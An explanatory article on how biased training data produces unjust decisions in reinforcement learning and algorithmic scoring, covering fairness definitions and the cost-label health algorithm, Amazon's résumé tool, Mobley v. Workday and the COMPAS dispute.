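# Biased training data in deep reinforcement learning: how it leads to unjust decisions and how it can be detected and corrected

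## What counts as biased data and as an unjust decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, from the results of many decisions, which actions bring the most reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the program's rule for choosing actions, or its estimates of how good each action is. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, and decisions about people, such as which job applicants get an interview and which patients get a scarce treatment. What the program learns about those people comes from its training data. If the data reflect past discrimination, or barely cover some group, the program can learn to treat that group worse even if nobody intended it. Whether this has happened in a given case is hard to establish, partly because "biased" and "unjust" each have several meanings, and even in small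 examples the same data or decision can fit one meaning but not another.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

One example is PowerED, a health programme for people who take opioids for pain. It enrolled patients who had left a hospital emergency department and had recently misused their medication. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement learning system chose one of three contacts for each patient: a recorded phone call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, so the system had to identify which patients needed a live call. The trial report, *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, covers 2,439 weekly contacts with 228 patients.

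The system that makes the choice is the agent. The state is what the agent knows about a patient that week, here mainly the pain and opioid use that the patient reported for the week before. The action is one of the three calls. Afterwards the agent receives a reward, a number that rises as the patient's reported risk falls. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted return:

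G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ next week's, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a live call scores −1 this week, because it takes a counsellor's time, and +2 in each of the next two weeks, while a recorded call scores +1 now and nothing later. (These numbers and all the patient counts below are invented.) With γ at 0.9, the live call is worth −1 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 2.42, against 1 for the recorded call. With γ at 0.2, the live call is worth −0.52, so the recorded call is better. Q(s, a) is the long-run worth of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on.

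An agent can learn these values from recorded decisions, from a simulator or from human ratings. PowerED's agent learned as it went along. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) then trained new policies on the record of its weekly contacts. Learning from a fixed record, with no new trials, is called offline reinforcement learning. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions, which was another algorithm in PowerED and would mostly be loan officers in a bank's files.

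A simulator is a program that imitates how people respond. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes work in which an agent learned to distribute vaccines across a simulated network of contacts, losing reward for each person newly sick. What the agent learned could only be as good as the model of who meets whom. When training uses human ratings, people compare outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Developers of language models use this method. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) lists the method's fairness among the field's open questions.

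### Four faults in the data

The most familiar kind of biased data is a record of discriminatory decisions. If loan officers turned down creditworthy Black applicants, an agent that learns to copy the officers will turn down similar applicants.

A second fault is the proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives examples such as arrest as a proxy for crime and prescribed pain medication as a proxy for a patient's pain.

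Outcomes may also exist only for people who received a certain decision, a problem known as selective labels. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. (What this does to a learned policy varies from case to case.)

Finally, the data may include too few people from a group. If a hospital had treated 2,000 white patients and 15 Native American patients, an agent trained on its records would have very little data from which to learn how Native American patients respond to a live call.

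Much of the literature uses other names for these faults. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* uses "measurement bias" for the proxy problem and "representation bias" for unrepresentative samples. Its term "historical bias" covers not only discriminatory decisions but any mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should reflect.

Whether a gap between groups in the data counts as bias depends on what the analyst assumes about the world. If one group of patients reports less pain than another, an analyst can take the reports as accurate, or can assume that the groups feel the same pain and that the reports are misleading. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats these as rival worldviews. The reports alone cannot show which is right, though outside evidence sometimes can. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans are more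 sensitive to pain yet often report fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons. An agent that takes the reports as accurate would rate these patients as needing a counsellor less. The error is in the state, so an agent could act on it even if its reward were measured perfectly.

### Three definitions of a fair decision

Z is a patient's group (1 or 2), A = 1 means the patient gets a live call, and Y = 1 means the patient needs one. The group is the sensitive attribute, meaning that unequal treatment based on it is suspect.

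Demographic parity means that each group receives the decision at the same rate:

P(A = 1 | Z = 1) = P(A = 1 | Z = 2)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only the people who qualify:

P(A = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1) = P(A = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 2)

Counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It concerns one person at a time, and asks whether that person would have received the same decision had their sensitive attribute been different:

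P(A(Z←1) = 1 | H) = P(A(Z←2) = 1 | H)

H is the patient's history so far, and A(Z←2) is the action the patient would receive if their group were 2. Changing the group also changes whatever the group affects, such as how the patient reports pain. Wang and colleagues introduced a version for sequential decisions, which *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses. This version requires the equality to hold at every step, with the patient's past actions and background factors held fixed.

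Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. In each group, 40 patients feel pain at level 4 out of 10, 30 at level 6 and 30 at level 8, and anyone at 5 or above needs a live call with a counsellor. Patients in group 1 report their pain accurately, while those in group 2 report two points less than they feel, so their reports are 2, 4 and 6. The policy gives a live call to everyone who reports 5 or more. It violates demographic parity because 60% of group 1 get a call but only 30% of group 2 do. It also violates equal opportunity because all 60 patients who need a call in group 1 get one, but only 30 of the 60 in group 2 do.

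Kusner and colleagues test counterfactual fairness in three steps. For a patient in group 2 who reports a 4, the first step uses the report and the group to infer the background fact that this patient feels a 6. The second step changes the group to 1. The third recomputes the report and the decision. The patient would have reported a 6 and received a live call. The chance of a call rises from 0 to 1, so the policy is unfair to this patient, even though the group is not one of its inputs. Hiding the sensitive attribute from the agent does not help when other variables carry the same information.

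If the reports were instead accurate and group 2 had less pain, 30 of its patients might need a counsellor, compared with 60 in group 1. The same policy would still make 60 live calls to group 1 and 30 to group 2. Demographic parity would still fail, but equal opportunity would now hold. A regulator with only the call log could not tell the two situations apart. Testing for equal opportunity would not help either if the regulator measured need by reported pain. In the first situation, everyone who reports a 5 or more gets a call, so the policy would pass the test even though it misses patients who need a counsellor but report less than 5.

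Hardt and colleagues point out that a policy can meet demographic parity by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, which happens easily when data on the second group are thin. In the table's last row, the programme still has 90 calls but splits them evenly. It picks carefully in group 1 but at random in group 2, where it has little data.

| Situation | Live calls, group 1 and 2 | Share of those in need who get one | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Counterfactual fairness |
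|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 under-reports its pain | 60 and 30 | 100% and 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Group 2 has less pain | 60 and 30 | 100% and 100% | Fails | Holds | Depends on why pain differs |
| Group 2 has less pain; calls split evenly, at random in group 2 | 45 and 45 | 75% and 45% | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The entry "depends on why pain differs" points to a disagreement about whether the cause of pain should matter. If belonging to group 1 causes the extra pain, say by steering people into heavier work, then a group 2 patient would have had more pain as a member of group 1, and allocating calls by pain violates counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of result. In their loan example, a decision based on who will truly default is unfair if the sensitive attribute is a cause of default, because people have been disadvantaged by something outside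 their control. Someone running a clinic may well reply that calls should go to the patients in most pain, whatever caused it.

Researchers also dispute how much the causal definition adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. A simple model illustrates the first claim. If the background factors are distributed identically in both groups, a decision based only on them must produce each outcome at the same rate in both. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Other critics doubt that "the same patient, but of another race" describes anything definite, since on some accounts race partly consists of the social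 circumstances that the thought experiment has to vary or hold fixed.

### Fair actions and fair outcomes

All three definitions, as stated so far, concern what the policy does. But an agent's actions also affect the situations in which it acts later. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, therefore separate action fairness, which is equality across groups in what the policy does, from outcome fairness, which is equality in what happens to people as a result. In their example, a job-training scheme admits two groups equally, but fewer members of one group finish because they lack transport or have children to look after. In data from a real training programme, Bian and colleagues found that members of one group were almost 20% less likely to get an internship than members of another.

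The same can happen with phone calls. Suppose each group of 100 gets 60 live calls. Group 1 patients pick up 50 of theirs, and group 2 patients, more of whom work shifts, pick up 30. If each completed call lowers a patient's risk score by 4 points, the average fall is 2.0 points per patient in group 1 and 1.2 in group 2, so equal actions produce unequal outcomes. To equalise the outcomes, the programme would have to offer live calls to all 100 patients in group 2, half of whom would pick up, and that breaks demographic parity. Calling at a different hour might work better, but an agent can only choose from the actions it has. Bian and colleagues stress that a policy controls outcomes indirectly, through its actions and the way people respond, so a policy that is fair in both senses may not exist.

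An auditor could perhaps leave the second comparison to someone else for a one-off decision, but not for a sequential agent, because the outcomes become next week's states and rewards. If missed calls appear in the data as live calls that did no good, the agent may learn to offer group 2 fewer of them, and a gap in outcomes becomes a gap in actions. Gajane and colleagues cite several studies in which fairness constraints on a single decision, applied without regard to later effects, harmed the groups concerned. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes short-term from long-term fairness. Short-term fairness means equality in the decisions made about the people now in the system. Long-term fairness means that the groups end up with the same distribution of characteristics, which in PowerED might be the same distribution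 of pain and opioid risk in week 12.

### When a disparity is an injustice

A gap on any of these measures is a reason to suspect injustice, but further facts can overturn the suspicion. Will Fleisher defends this view in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* with examples of a fair system that shows a gap and an unfair one that doesn't. In the first, a system gives vouchers for free anger-management counselling to defendants it rates as likely to commit violence while on bail. Men offend more often, and the system flags harmless men more often than harmless women, but a man who gets a free voucher he didn't need has little to complain about. In the second, a college admits equal numbers from two racial groups but chooses accurately among white applicants and at random among Black ones, which is plainly unfair.

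A special case is levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other. The counselling programme could reach demographic parity in the first situation by cutting group 1 from 60 live calls to 30, but nobody in group 2 would be better off.

Not everyone accepts that the measures are only evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden holds that one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. Calibration requires that a given risk score correspond to the same actual rate of the predicted event in every group. Deborah Hellman treats a difference in the balance of errors as only suggestive of unfairness. Fleisher's position seems safer for anyone auditing a system, if only because several popular measures cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ.

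The evidence alone does not establish injustice. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that an objection to a group difference needs a moral reason, and philosophers have offered several. One is unequal treatment. The patient who gets a recording for a pain level of 6 can object on this ground, because a group 1 patient with the same pain gets a counsellor. Hedden's argument also concerns unequal treatment, since he thinks that using a score with a different meaning for each group treats people differently because of their group.

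Others look at who bears the mistakes. In the first situation, the policy overlooks 30 patients who need help, all in group 2. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that a decision-maker must care equally about each group, and they treat an uneven balance of errors as a sign that it does not. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to models that work less well for disadvantaged groups when the developer could improve them at reasonable cost.

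The remaining view concerns results, meaning who gets the counselling, the loan or the job, and whether the decision adds to a disadvantage that earlier injustice created. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, would treat this as a question of distributive justice, separate from whether the procedure was fair.

These views differ on whether the shift workers who miss their calls have a complaint against the policy. On the first two views they have none, because they received the same offers as everyone else and the agent made no error about their pain, but on the third they may have a strong one.

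### The first fairness rule for reinforcement learning

Fairness entered reinforcement learning with Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier research had dealt with decisions that do not change the world in which the next decision takes place. Jabbari and colleagues had in mind a firm whose hiring shapes both its workforce and its future pool of applicants. Their rule forbids an agent to prefer an action with lower long-run reward:

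if Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′), the agent must choose a with at least the probability of a′

With high probability, the rule applies in every state and every round, including while the agent is still learning. This matters because being turned away affects a person even when the agent is only experimenting.

An optimal policy can obey the rule without loss, but the rule can make learning much slower. Until the agent has good evidence that one action is better, it must choose each with equal probability. Jabbari and colleagues show how long getting this evidence can take with an example of n states in a row. In each state, "right" moves the agent one state along and "left" sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. The agent cannot know whether "right" is better than "left" until it has seen the last state, so it must choose at random at every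 step, and it gets there only after n − 1 "rights" in a row. With 20 states, that takes about a million steps on average, whereas an agent free of the rule could get there in 19. With k actions, on the order of kⁿ rounds is not enough for any agent that obeys the rule exactly to come close to the best policy, so the time needed grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

Tolerating small differences in quality mostly removes the problem, but tolerating small differences in the probabilities does not. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for a rule that forbids favouring an action only if it is worse than another by more than a set margin. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. They prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable.

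Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a minimum. It still allows what they call "conditional discrimination", in which a firm favours group 1 whenever group 1 is the better choice but chooses between the groups with equal probability whenever group 2 is better. Later work has mostly turned to other definitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022), for example, contrasts its own groupwise conditions with Jabbari and colleagues' comparison of actions.

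The rule has a more serious limit when data are biased, because it treats the measured reward as correct. If patients in group 2 under-report how much a live call helped them, the measured long-run reward of a live call may fall below that of a recording. The rule would then forbid the agent from favouring the live call, even though those patients need it.

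## How did biased records distort decisions in health care and hiring?

The systems described here score or rank people, and a person or a fixed rule then acts on the result. None of them used reinforcement learning, but they are the best-documented evidence of how biased data affect decisions once a system is in use. That evidence is much stronger in health care, where researchers obtained a commercial algorithm's inputs and outputs and knew exactly what it predicted, which outsiders rarely manage. The two hiring cases are a news report based on unnamed sources and a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

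### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

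The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put the patient forward for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

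Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnosis counts depend partly on who gets to see a doctor, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had test results, which showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

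The algorithm had no information about race, but the quantity it learned to predict, called its label, introduced bias. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, a proxy label for health need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same predicted cost, and so the same score.

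The hospital's records cannot establish why Black patients cost less. All of the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them may also reduce spending. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care.

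Some common fairness tests would not have revealed the problem. The scores were well calibrated for cost, with average later costs of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients in the top 5% of scores. A test for demographic parity would have been even more misleading, because the algorithm already selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, but they were so much sicker that their share should have been even higher.

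The size of the increase depends on the comparison. In the simulation behind the study's best-known figure, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance. The figure therefore measures the size of the gap, and a new label would probably not close all of it.

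For a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's own data. The models differed only in the label they predicted, and again none used race as an input. The table gives results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
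| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused the disparity.

The cost label has some justification, because one aim of these programmes is to save money and the patients with the largest future bills may have the most to gain. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent the medical crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. An administrator who cared only about money might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. That change alone raises the share of selected patients who are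 Black by about half.

Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those of them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. In the maker's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then used existing records to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. No hospital had yet used the new label to choose patients, but when the study appeared, the maker planned to build on this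 work in a future version of the product.

The evidence that biased data affected decisions is unusually strong in this case. The researchers measured the gap in spending, showed that the algorithm reproduced it, and counted the patients on each side of the cut-off. Black patients below the cut-off missed automatic consideration for extra care, but the study did not track whether they became sicker as a result, so harm to their health is inferred. Such harm is plausible if the programme helps the sickest patients most, as the health systems assume.

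### Are cost labels still in use?

Cost was the industry's standard prediction target when Obermeyer and colleagues wrote. They cite a 2016 Society of Actuaries review that judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools, so if only one maker had changed what its algorithm predicted, most of the field would have stayed the same.

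More recent work shows that the problem is easy to reproduce, but does not show how common it still is. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a method that looks for biased labels by comparing how readily a model learns them for each group. Its developers applied it to insurance claims data with the same three labels as in the table above, and needed only 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the total-cost label again showed a difference between the two groups, but the chronic-conditions label did not.

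A 2026 paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, lists using cost as a measure of need among four recurrent failures in health data science. It argues that the cost label would have passed an ordinary validity check, because spending is easy to measure and models predict it well. This convincingly explains why such labels might persist. Neither paper counts the hospitals that still choose patients by predicted cost, so the current extent of the practice is unknown.

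### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the most famous hiring algorithm that learned to prefer men. Almost everything public about it comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. No outside researcher has published an analysis of the tool or its data.

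According to these sources, a team at Amazon began building the programs in 2014 to review résumés and rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the models to find patterns in résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. The models learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One source said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

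The last detail suggests why deleting a few words may not be enough, since other wording can carry the same information about sex.

The flaw in the records is less clear because Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict, although people often describe the tool as having learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions. If the models predicted which applicants Amazon had hired, they could have learned from recruiters' discrimination. If they searched for résumés resembling those of existing engineers, a shortage of women in the data could have been enough to cause the bias, even if recruiters had treated every applicant fairly. Both explanations fit what Dastin's sources described, but they call for different corrections.

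It is also unclear whether Amazon's tool kept anyone from getting a job, and there is no public evidence that it harmed any particular woman. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for many kinds of job. Both the imbalance in the data and the penalty for women's résumés are known only from press reporting, though it is reasonable to infer that one led to the other.

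### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 employers rejected applications he had made through its software. Other applicants have since joined the case. They allege that Workday's AI tools disproportionately screen out Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this, and no court has found that the tools discriminate.

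The case concerns disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. Lin relied partly on the timing of Mobley's rejections. Some came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, which made it plausible that software had sent them without human review.

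The plaintiffs' allegations about the data resemble the story told about Amazon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes their claim that the algorithms train only on an employer's existing staff. They also allege that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday disputes that it trains its AI on employers' workforces, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Its lawyers told the court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI.

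Another of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Such a tool could work without learning from past hires. It might still disadvantage some groups, for instance by missing skills that applicants word in unfamiliar ways, but that would be a different fault from the one the plaintiffs describe.

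Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. That does not rule out discrimination, because the health algorithm did not use race either, and a résumé can reveal such traits indirectly. Mobley's lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. None of this is evidence that Workday's tools discriminated.

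In the main ruling of 2026, on June 22, Lin decided Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. On such a motion, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, compares this to asking "So what?" Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, describe a mixed result in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Hughes's disability claim also survived.

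Lin dismissed FaithLinh Rowe's claim that the tools discriminated against her as an Asian American, and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring. Lin rejected both because the plaintiffs had added them without the court's permission, so the ruling did not decide whether either was true. It also did not affect Mobley's claim on behalf of Black applicants.

On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed the request on November 10. It also asked Lin to break up the existing age collective, a group of more than 15,000 people who have chosen to join the age claim. Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

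Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that employers make the hiring decisions and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs' case has a serious gap, because a disparate impact claim requires proof that a particular practice caused the disparity.

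Workday also argues that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument seems much weaker, because most job applications fail at any employer, so a list of failures would look similar even if the software had reduced someone's chances. A useful test would compare how often similarly qualified applicants from different groups advance when the feature is on.

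Employers control hiring, but Workday's ratings may still influence their decisions. In the health programme, doctors had control over many enrolments, yet the enrolled group still closely followed the algorithm's scores. The court has not decided whether recruiters defer to Workday's ratings in the same way.

The number of rejections can't show whether the tool was biased either. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of an offer, about 1 person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But applicants' chances differ widely, and whatever leads one employer to reject a person may well lead the next to do the same, so long runs of rejections must be much more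 common than that. Mobley's record is a reason to investigate, but a poor match between him and the jobs could also explain it.

The records that could distinguish them are hard to get. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that the company did not control it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some outside parties the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday instead. The lack of evidence so far is therefore at least partly due to who holds the data.

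The plaintiffs have alleged but not yet proved that the training data were biased, that the tools learned the bias, and that qualified people lost jobs because of it. The March hearing concerns only whether applicants can pursue their claims together. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove that the tools discriminated.

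## How did biased records distort decisions in policing, courts and welfare?

Researchers could show that the health algorithm was biased because the hospital had measures of illness as well as spending. Courts, police forces and welfare offices seldom have a second measure. They mostly learn of an offence when the police arrest someone, and of a wrongful benefit claim when an official investigates it, so their records depend on whom police and officials chose to investigate. Bias is therefore harder to establish in the systems described here, and in the best-known case each side had correct figures to support its position. None of these systems used reinforcement learning.

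### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe developed COMPAS, a commercial score for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts people as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treats any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

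| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate: share of those with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest who had a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
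| Positive predictive value: share of those with a higher-risk label who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

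Northpointe based its reply on the last row. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) recounts the company's argument that people with a higher-risk label reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica made a similar point about the individual scores, which were roughly calibrated.

Differences in criminal history account for only part of the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

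ProPublica's figures describe risk scores but don't show how closely judges followed them. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a hypothetical rule that gives everyone labelled higher-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, Black defendants would receive a higher average penalty than White defendants. The difference would equal the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were ten months longer than the minimum, the COMPAS rates would give a difference of about two months.

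### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the quantities in the dispute are tied together by arithmetic. Take N people, of whom a share p, the base rate, reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The score correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N people. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

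FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people flagged by a risk score reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the score misses 40% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4), but the base rate of reoffending is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Of 100 people in the first group, 50 reoffend and the score flags 30 of them. Since only 60% of flags are correct, it also flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. Of 100 people in the second group, 30 reoffend and the score flags 18 of them, along with 12 of the 70 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.17. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

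In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the Black base rate had been 39% and the other two terms in the formula had stayed the same, the formula would give a Black false positive rate of 27% instead of 45%. That is close to the White rate of 23%, so most of the gap that ProPublica found corresponds to the difference in recorded base rates.

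When base rates differ between groups, no score can have equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates unless it produces no false positives. Someone has to choose which equality to give up, and some choices greatly increase other errors. For example, lowering the Black false positive rate to the White rate while keeping PPV equal would mean labelling about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend as low-risk, up from 28%.

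Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal PPV may sometimes be better, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference in PPV allows a much wider range of error rates. But a higher-risk label would then mean something different for each group, which is the kind of unequal treatment Brian Hedden objects to.

### What an arrest record leaves out

The argument so far assumes the base rates are accurate, but they use new arrests as a proxy label for new crimes. The police may arrest an innocent person, and they fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police forces cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the base rate p is wrong, and so is every rate calculated from the same records.

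Suppose that half of each group reoffends, and that the police catch every reoffender in group 1 but only 60% of those in group 2, regardless of their scores. The recorded base rates are then 0.5 and 0.3, as in the earlier example. The score again flags 50 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2, and 60% of the flagged people in each group have a new arrest, so the score is fair by Northpointe's test.

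But the police caught only 60% of the flagged people in group 2 who reoffended. They caught 18, so all 30 flagged people in that group reoffended. A flag therefore means a 60% chance of reoffending in group 1 and a 100% chance in group 2. The true false positive rates are 0.40 and zero. An auditor with only the arrest records would not see these differences.

These numbers are extreme, and nobody knows how much of the 12-point gap in Broward County comes from policing. If the police watched Black residents more closely, the real gap is smaller than the recorded one. (Patrols sent to places with many past arrests could also widen it over time.)

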